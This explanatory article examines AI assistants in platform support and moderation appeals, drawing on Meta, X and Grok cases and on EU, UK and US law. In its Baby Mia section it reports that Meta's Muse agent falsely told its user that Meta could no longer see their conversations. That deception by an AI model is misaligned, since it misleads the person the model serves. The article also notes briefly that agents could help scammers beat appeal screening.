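The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, heard similar complaints when it took its first case about a banned account. The Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes more than 750 public comments, many from people who had received no explanation or couldn't appeal. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Some had opened a new account just to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that advertises round-the-clock support. They got no meaningful help, and a few lost the new account too, for evading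 the original ban.

The ban in the case was correct. An Instagram user with over 70,000 followers had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta had already restricted his account ten times. If an assistant could lift bans, he could ask it to lift his. But the journalist had also needed someone with power to listen to her, and Meta reviewed the threats only after she complained to employees she happened to know.

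### Who decides an appeal?

Constantin writes that Meta said in March it would give AI more power to handle appeals, but Meta's own statements don't go that far. Its page about its new enforcement systems says that people make "the final decision on appeals of account disablement". Its announcement the same month is vaguer and gives people "a key role". Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), from three months earlier, says that appeals come with "AI assistance for eligible cases".

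All three statements could be true at once. An AI might read the appeal and recommend an answer, which an employee then approves in a few seconds. That would fit the complaints about instant rejections, though those are anecdotes and some may concern appeals that never qualified for human review. Hanson's one-week wait fits almost any process. So there is no good evidence that AI alone decides these appeals, but the phrase "final decision" is very weak evidence of how carefully anybody reads them. Meta could clear this up by publishing how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the AI.

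Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told the Times that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts, and that its new tools catch 10% more violations than its staff do, with 13% fewer mistakes. The improvement is much smaller than the 60% Meta reported for adult sexual solicitation, perhaps because it covers more kinds of violation. The new tools would still make 87 mistakes for every 100 made by staff, and those 87 people would need a working appeal.

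The figure also compares the new tools with people, but older software banned the five accounts, so the figure doesn't show how much less likely the same bans would be today. And if Hanson's ban was a mistake, the age of the tool doesn't explain why the appeal failed to correct it.

### Three job listings in Brazil

In late April 2026, Meta's AI flagged three job listings on the Facebook page of Gazeta de Vargem Grande, a newspaper in a small town north of São Paulo. Meta suspended the page, which had 45,000 followers. The paper's managers said they had verified the jobs with the companies offering them. They had recovered the page through customer support after two similar suspensions, but this time they couldn't reach anyone.

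The newspaper's editors sued, and on 26 May a judge gave Meta five days to restore the page or pay 500 reais (about $97) a day. Weeks later, the page was still offline and the editors hadn't reached a person, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine*. The editor, Lígia Ligabue, said bots don't understand the paper's role in the town.

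The Brazilian nonprofit CTRL+Z has counted 154 complaints from journalists and news outlets about suspended or blocked accounts since 2025, including 57 in 2026. The count is preliminary, and a complaint doesn't prove that the platform made a mistake. CTRL+Z has also documented 42 complaints in which the platform's decision was reversed on appeal.

Emília Bizzotto, an independent journalist, lost her Instagram account twice after somebody hacked it and allegedly used it to distribute illegal content. She got it back on 6 July, after a long court battle and questions from LatAm Journalism Review. In the meantime she worked from a temporary account with 300 followers instead of 8,000.

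### Baby Mia

Joe Thomas makes epoxy countertops in South Carolina and finds customers through Facebook ads. In November 2026, Meta suspended his business's pages for about a week. An AI agent then helped him sue Meta for $75,000.

Koebler (2026), in *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta*, the original report for 404 Media, identifies Baby Mia as Muse, an agent Meta offers to carry out tasks for people. For several months it had run parts of Thomas's business, including making videos and posting them on his pages. According to Koebler, Meta's moderation system disabled the pages because it misidentified the agent as a hacker. If so, Meta locked a customer out of his pages for using its own agent as intended.

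Documents confirm only some of this story. Koebler obtained the lawsuit from the court, and a form from Senator Tim Scott's office lists Baby Mia as an AI assistant to be kept informed. Meta hasn't commented publicly, so the reason for the suspension is less certain. The lawsuit's claim that Thomas lost at least $25,000 worth of work is untested. He says the agent "filed the whole lawsuit herself", but he signed the papers, as Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026) points out. The agent also told Thomas that Meta could no longer see their conversations, which Koebler told him was false.

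The agent sent more than 100 emails, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… meta*. It contacted the FBI and two federal regulators, and Thomas says it faxed the White House. Koebler received four emails, three of which went to spam. None of these messages seems to have reached anyone at Meta who could help until Scott's office got involved. Then an employee contacted Thomas, and he soon had his pages back.

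A connection between Muse and the security system might have prevented all of this. When Thomas linked the agent, Meta's software could have recorded the account owner's approval, and the security system could have checked that record before treating the agent as an intruder. The approval would need its own proof of identity, because a thief who had taken over the pages could also link an agent.

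### The case for letting the assistant decide

An assistant that can only sympathise adds a step between the user and anyone who can change the decision. The user explains her problem, gets a polite answer and has to explain everything again somewhere else. She may also lose time she needs for an appeal, because a helpful conversation feels like progress. A company can then point to its fast replies even though no more people get their accounts back.

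Most of the people in these stories who got help had connections or attracted attention. Meta restored Athenia Rodney's hacked accounts after the Times intervened, Thomas had a senator's help, and Bizzotto had a court case and a reporter. The threatened journalist had friends at Meta. Most banned users have none of these. An assistant that could fix mistakes would give a teenager or a market trader some of the access a senator's office has now, at any hour and in their own language.

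Mistakes are also common enough to justify the effort. Platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the bloc's platform law, according to the European Commission. That figure covers only appealed decisions and combines single posts with whole accounts, so the rate for bans could be quite different. Still, nearly 50 million appeals succeeded, and the users who made them had to wait for an answer.

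Some mistakes take little judgement to correct. Login records can show that a stranger took over Bizzotto's account before the illegal content appeared. The companies named in the Gazeta's job listings can confirm that the jobs exist. An integrated assistant could ask for this evidence, check it and restore the account within minutes, while a reviewer in another department might not open the file for a week.

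The danger is that rightly banned users will ask too, and will keep asking. Suppose 10,000 banned users appeal and 3,000 of the bans were mistakes. In each attempt, the assistant restores a wrongly banned user 80% of the time, and a rightly banned user fools it 5% of the time. These rates are invented. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, the share of users restored after n attempts is:

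share restored = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts allowed | Wrongly banned users restored (out of 3,000) | Rightly banned users restored (out of 7,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 350 |
| 3 | 2,976 | 998 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 2,809 |

If each user gets one attempt and the alternative is a week's wait, the assistant spares 2,400 people a total of 16,800 days without their accounts. After three attempts, nearly everyone who deserves to return has done so, and further attempts mostly help people who don't. The formula assumes that each attempt is independent, which probably overstates the assistant's benefit. A scammer can learn from each refusal, and an honest user with an unusual case may fail every time for the same reason.

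A platform could therefore start by giving the assistant powers that do little harm when it is wrong, such as pausing the deletion of an account. Hanson faced the permanent loss of her data, and a pause would have kept it safe while someone looked at her case, even if the account stayed offline. Letting banned users download their data is riskier, since a thief who has taken over an account could request the download.

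### How much is an explanation worth?

An assistant that can't change a moderation decision can still explain it. Two studies of Reddit, where mostly volunteer moderators remove posts, suggest that explanations are more useful to users than they might seem. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 users a few hours after a removal. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand why it had happened. Those who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

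*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, found that in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts, users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots in this respect, which is encouraging for a chat assistant. But moderators chose which removals to explain, and they may have favoured users who looked willing to learn.

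These findings apply best to someone who has lost one post but kept her account, because an explanation can teach her the rule before she posts again. A permanently banned user has no next post to improve, and if the ban was a mistake, she has no lesson to learn. She can still use the name of the rule and a link to the post to see what to dispute.

An explanation also has to be right. The Oversight Board thinks AI assistants could help explain Meta's rules at important moments, but wants their answers to match the policies. Those policies currently contradict each other on how many strikes lead to a 30-day restriction.

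Appeals don't always make people feel better treated. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested several forms of appeal in an online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made participants see an automated decision as fairer or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants challenged the decision itself, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A friendlier appeal form or assistant may therefore do little for trust. Appeals may still be useful, since Hanson would presumably care more about getting her business back than about how the process felt.

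### Power, a referral or more staff

If a platform doesn't want its assistant to lift bans, it could require the assistant to pass disputed cases to a person, but this would help only if that person can act on them. In an unverified comment in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, one user said that a supervisor on a Meta support team had sent repeated template replies and then blocked further messages. A supervisor who can only send templates is, like a chatbot, an extra layer between the user and anyone who can change the decision, and employing one costs more than running a chatbot.

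The reviewer also needs the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms. When a platform doesn't send it the disputed content, it makes a procedural decision in the user's favour without reviewing the case (*Transparency Report*, 2026). MyJoyOnline reports that Meta supplied relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes over account bans, or about 2%. In the other cases, users could reach an independent reviewer but couldn't get anyone to examine what they had done.

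The Oversight Board says an appeal isn't effective if it runs through the same automated process that made the mistake, "expecting different results with the same inputs". It wants users to be able to give written reasons and human review to concentrate on borderline cases. An assistant could help by asking a confused or upset user what happened, learning, for example, that she lost control of her account on a particular date, and attaching her own words to the appeal.

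In *AppealMod* (2024), Atreja, Im and colleagues built a system for a Reddit community with over 29 million users that asked banned users for more information before a moderator saw their appeals. In a four-month randomised experiment, many people dropped out at this stage, and moderators had to look at only 30% of the appeals. They still granted roughly as many as in the control group, so the extra step seems to have turned away few people who deserved to return.

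At ten minutes each, reading all 10,000 appeals in the earlier example would take about 1,670 hours, or an eight-hour day for 208 people. Reading 30% of them would take 500 hours, or a day for about 63 people.

Agents like Baby Mia could undo much of this saving. The questions worked partly because answering them took effort, and an agent can answer them for a scammer in seconds. Platforms might have to ask for things an agent can't easily invent, such as a login from a device the account owner used before the ban.

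However good the assistant's questions are, somebody still has to read the answers. Yet Meta cut its moderation staff for the EU by 23%, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to roughly 5,900 (Drecksler, 2026). Not all of the people it cut would have handled appeals, and better tools may have replaced some of their work. But if Meta used its AI to reduce routine reviews and kept more of these people for appeals, it could give users like Hanson a second review without letting a chatbot overrule a ban.

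These remedies might not have helped the Gazeta. Luã Cruz, CTRL+Z's litigation director, says Meta delays complying with court orders as a legal strategy and often gives in only when the fines exceed the cost of ignoring the orders. Meta told LatAm Journalism Review that it doesn't comment on ongoing cases. If Cruz is right, the page stayed offline because Meta chose to delay. At 500 reais a day, ignoring the judge for a month would cost the company about $2,900.

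## What does the law require?

None of the main platform laws in the EU, the United Kingdom or the United States requires a company to isolate its chat assistant from ranking or enforcement. EU law comes closest, because it stops platforms from leaving appeals entirely to software and limits what they can do with chats. It also requires some connections, because a platform must explain a suspension to the user and can't do so without passing on information from its enforcement system.

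### A suspended user who can reach only a chatbot

Suppose the user with the corrected screenshot lives in the EU and can find no help except the chat assistant. Her rights come mainly from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. The Council of the EU has published the adopted text.

Article 12 requires online services to have a point of contact where users can reach them quickly. Users must be able to choose a means of communication that doesn't "solely rely on automated tools". Recital 43, one of the law's explanatory notes, lists chatbots among the acceptable channels, provided that users know they are talking to one. A platform may therefore have an assistant respond to support requests first, but it breaks the law if the support service has no human staff.

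An Amsterdam court decided a similar case in July 2024. Danny Mekić, a legal academic with a paid X account, had posted criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. X's software wrongly associated the post with child abuse, and X hid his account from search results and from the feeds of people who didn't follow him. Mekić found out from other users. When he complained, X replied that a specialist would review his request and "may get back to you in select cases". Its lawyers explained the restriction three months later.

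The Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled that X's standard reply didn't address Mekić's questions and that listing an email address was not enough. It gave X two weeks to provide a proper point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay, up to €100,000. X pointed to the scale of its platform, but the court expected more effort from a large platform. A chatbot would have replied to Mekić faster than X's lawyers did, but without a record of his case, its answer would have been no more useful than the standard reply.

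Article 17 would help our user more, because it entitles her to a statement of reasons by the day the suspension begins. The statement must tell her:

- what the platform did and, where relevant, for how long
- the facts it relied on, and whether it was acting on a report of illegal content
- whether software detected the post or helped make the decision
- which rule or law she broke, and why the post broke it
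- how to challenge the decision

Platforms owe users the same kind of explanation whether they remove a post, demote it or stop payments. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) stresses that platforms must send it without waiting for the user to ask. X argued in court that this was disproportionate, but the DSA provision has no general exception for large workloads.

An assistant can help her understand the statement, but a chat in which she has to ask the right questions can't replace it. The short form suggested earlier for the assistant can't replace it either, because it leaves out whether anyone reported her. The official statement must include that fact where relevant, but should name the person who reported her only if strictly necessary.

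Article 17 exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which covers much ordinary spam but probably not three fans who post the same catchphrase. If X's spam software demoted their replies in the EU, X would owe each of them an explanation, even if their accounts were exempt from its visible labels.

Article 14 requires a platform's terms to describe its moderation tools, including algorithmic decisions and human review, in clear and unambiguous language. Our user should be able to learn from the terms whether software alone can suspend her. If the platform searches chats for violations, it should probably disclose that too. Two Meta pages give different thresholds for a 30-day ban, which would be hard to defend under this rule if both pages count as part of its terms.

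### Who may decide her appeal?

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. It expressly covers suspended accounts, so the platform needs a complaint route that works for people who can't log in normally. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone.

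The assistant may collect a user's evidence, file the complaint and recommend a result, but EU law does not allow it to be the only decision-maker. This rule is the closest EU law comes to separation of duties. Adding a second AI model to check the first would not satisfy the rule, however different the two models were.

The rule makes no exception for decisions in the user's favour, so an assistant that lifted bans by itself in response to complaints would seem to break it. A platform might argue that it was correcting its own obvious mistake, not deciding a complaint. The platform would be less likely to break the rule if the assistant only paused the deletion of an account until a person had looked at the case.

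However, Article 20(6) doesn't cover the original suspension, which the DSA allows software to impose alone. It also sets no minimum standard for supervision, so an employee who approves an AI's recommendation every four seconds might satisfy the wording. The reviewer can be the same person who imposed the suspension. Small and micro enterprises are exempt from Article 20 altogether.

### Chats that shape the feed

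Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms the main criteria that decide what their ranking systems show, and why those criteria matter. If conversations with an assistant were among the most significant criteria, the terms would have to mention them. This disclosure does little for a user who has lost her account, but it matters once she gets it back.

Article 38 gives her stronger protection by requiring very large platforms to offer a version of each ranking system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests, and it includes inferring from a chat that she likes camping. Choosing this version should therefore stop her chats from shaping her feed.

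The option of a non-profiled feed helps only if people can find it and it stays on. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the difficulty of finding this feed on Facebook and Instagram and saving the choice permanently. In October 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom won a case against Meta in Amsterdam over this problem. The court held that Meta had broken Article 27, according to the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin.

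The DSA bans advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions. Meta's promise to keep these subjects out of its advertising is therefore a legal duty in the EU. Neither the ban nor the promise covers ordinary posts.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the reuse of chats for incompatible purposes (purpose limitation). To judge compatibility, Article 6(4) looks at how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which the person gave the data, how sensitive it is, what the reuse could do to them, and what safeguards exist. Here is how the test might apply to a conversation with a support assistant:

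| Reuse of the chat | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Deciding the appeal she is writing | Compatible, because this is why she wrote it. |
| Detecting thieves who use the assistant to steal accounts | Probably compatible, because users would expect a support service to protect their accounts. |
| Choosing posts or advertisements for her | Probably incompatible, because she was trying to recover an account. The platform would need her consent. |
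| Banning a second account she mentioned | Doubtful. Enforcement is related to her appeal, but the consequences are serious and she was asking for help. |

A company can avoid much of this test by naming feeds and advertisements as purposes before the conversation starts, as Meta did in 2025 for the regions its announcement covered. It still needs a legal ground for using the data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's own.

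The Digital Markets Act adds a stricter rule for companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a designated service with data from its other services, or move data between separate services, unless the user consents after being given a real choice. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper must wait a year before asking again for the same purpose. The rule doesn't prevent a gatekeeper from using data to meet a legal duty or to protect someone's life.

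The Commission decided in 2024 not to designate X as a gatekeeper, but Meta is one, so it would need our user's consent before a WhatsApp conversation with Meta AI could shape her Instagram feed. A chat inside Instagram is a harder case, because Meta could argue that the assistant is part of Instagram and that no data has moved between services.

### Chats that lead to a ban or the police

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that the person has explicitly consented to, that are necessary for a contract, or that are authorised by law. Where a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

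Moving one post down one person's feed would rarely be significant enough for the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to apply. A ban that closes a business probably would be, whether the evidence came from a post or a chat. Hidden restrictions can also qualify. In a separate case brought by Mekić, the court ordered X to explain the factors behind its automated decision, and Pinsent Masons reports that the court relied partly on Article 22. Leerssen notes that a Belgian court used the rules on automated decisions to award the politician Tom Vandendriessche €27,279.03 over restrictions Meta had placed on his visibility without telling him.

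A quick human approval may not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply if a model scores chats for violations and a reviewer nearly always agrees with it.

Users can also demand the records behind a decision. X gave Mekić heavily redacted moderation notes and claimed the redacted parts were trade secrets. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted notes and rejected most of X's objections, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X could withhold employees' names. It could also withhold the exact times of automated actions, because these might show bots how quickly its systems respond. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports a penalty of €4,000 a day for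 disobeying.

Under the ruling, a platform can't treat its moderation notes as secret just because its assistant has no access to them. But the duty to answer requests for the notes falls on the company, which can respond through another channel and limit the assistant's access to the record.

EU law may require a platform to tell the police when a chat suggests a threat to somebody's life. Under Article 18 of the DSA, a hosting service (one that stores information for its users) must promptly tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. This threshold seems lower than the "credible and imminent" one that OpenAI applied to the Tumbler Ridge shooter, because the crime only has to be likely and need not be imminent. If staff at a European social network had read similar chats with its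 assistant, the network might have had to report them.

Article 18 doesn't require companies to search for threats, and Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor users. Under Recital 56, the DSA provides no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes, so a company that wants to scan every chat needs another legal basis. It is unclear whether a company "becomes aware" of a threat when its software flags a chat that no employee has read. If so, scanning creates a duty to report that the company would not otherwise have.

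### Telling people they are talking to AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires a company that provides an AI system to make sure people know when they are dealing with one, unless this is obvious, as Pinsent Masons explains. In the EU, the rule would prevent cases like that of Cursor's chatbot, which signed its emails "Sam".

According to the law firm Reed Smith, the other duties that began on the same day cover synthetic content, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest. Systems already on the market got extra time to add machine-readable marks to what they generate, but only until 2 December 2026 according to SAIG, so all the duties should now apply.

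The first duty matters most for a support assistant, though it is modest. Our user learns from a label that she is talking to software, but not whether the software can see her record, change her account or report her.

### The investigation of Grok

Article 34 of the DSA also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the wider risks of their services every year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. These duties cover moderation systems and freedom of expression, so a platform of this size that replaced support staff with a chatbot should assess what happens to wrongly banned users. Neither article gives our suspended user a personal remedy.

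Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that X's three annual reports didn't assess Grok. Vergnolle examined the three available variants of Grok and concluded that it is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it in those reports.

The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act give companies opposite incentives when they classify an assistant. Under the first, a platform could avoid a risk assessment by calling its assistant a separate service. Under the second, a gatekeeper that treats the assistant as part of its platform could avoid having to ask users for consent to combine their data. Regulators should be suspicious of any company that makes both arguments.

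The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of women and children with Grok. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation mainly concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before launching them. The Commission also extended a case from December 2023 to cover X's ranking systems more fully, including its switch to a "Grok-based recommender system" (quoted in IT-Online).

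The Grok investigation was still undecided when Vergnolle's article appeared on 3 December 2026, and there is no sign of a finding on the new ranking system either. The Decoder reports that X's €120 million fine of December 2025 concerned deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to correct DSA violations (MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026)), but the plan presumably dealt with violations the Commission had already found.

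A decision on Grok could take a long time. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings about scam advertisements on 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years later. At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive in the second half of 2028, although the Commission has promised to prioritise the case. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that a company can reply to preliminary findings before any final decision, which may bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

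A Dutch court moved much faster. On 26 March 2026, it banned X and xAI from using Grok to undress Dutch residents in images without their explicit consent, and from producing or distributing child abuse material in the Netherlands. It also banned X from offering Grok on X while people could still use it to make such content, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*).

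That order is the closest a court has come to separating an assistant from a platform. But the court acted because of the images Grok produced, not because of any link to ranking or enforcement. X could comply by making Grok safe, without cutting any of its connections to the platform.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires social networks to have a complaints procedure, which must cover users they suspend over content they consider illegal. The Act has no equivalent of Article 20(6), so it doesn't itself require a person to decide complaints. Data protection law partly fills this gap. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's version of Article 22 to let companies automate more of their significant decisions, but they must tell the person affected and let her respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The UK has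 also kept purpose limitation.

The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over their moderation decisions, so a suspended American who can reach only a chatbot often has no legal remedy. Texas passed a law in 2021 that requires the largest social networks to explain removals and hear appeals. Industry groups challenged it, and in 2024 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts.

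American companies must report apparent child sexual exploitation once they know about it, but federal law doesn't require them to search for it. The law also lets them disclose messages to the authorities in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but doesn't require them to, whereas Article 18 makes a similar disclosure mandatory.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also report the number of these referrals to the state each year, without identifying anyone. The law doesn't require reports to the police. It exempts bots used only for customer service, such as a tool for resetting passwords, but might cover a general assistant that people treat as a friend.

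### The shared model

These laws address a shared model less than the other three ways to join an assistant to the other systems. None of them stops a platform from using one model to chat with users, rank their posts and judge their violations, or requires the model that checks a decision to be different from the one that proposed it. A platform has to describe its moderation tools and ranking criteria, but it doesn't have to reveal that it uses the same model family for moderation and ranking.

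The EU considered regulating ranking models more directly. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed adding the ranking systems of very large social networks to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but the final law left them out. Recital 118 instead places models built into very large platforms under the DSA's rules on risk.

Those rules could still apply to the consequences of sharing a model. Article 34 requires very large platforms to consider how people might deliberately manipulate their services. If spammers could use a public assistant to practise evading a related moderation model, the platform should assess and reduce that risk. It could use a different model, add fixed rules or increase human review. Article 15 requires most platforms to publish indicators of their moderation software's accuracy and possible error rate, though an overall error rate wouldn't show whether two systems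 fail on the same posts.

The Commission's case on X's ranking system may be the first to test any of this. But the case concerns the new system's risks, and the ranking model's relationship to the Grok assistant could have little to do with them.
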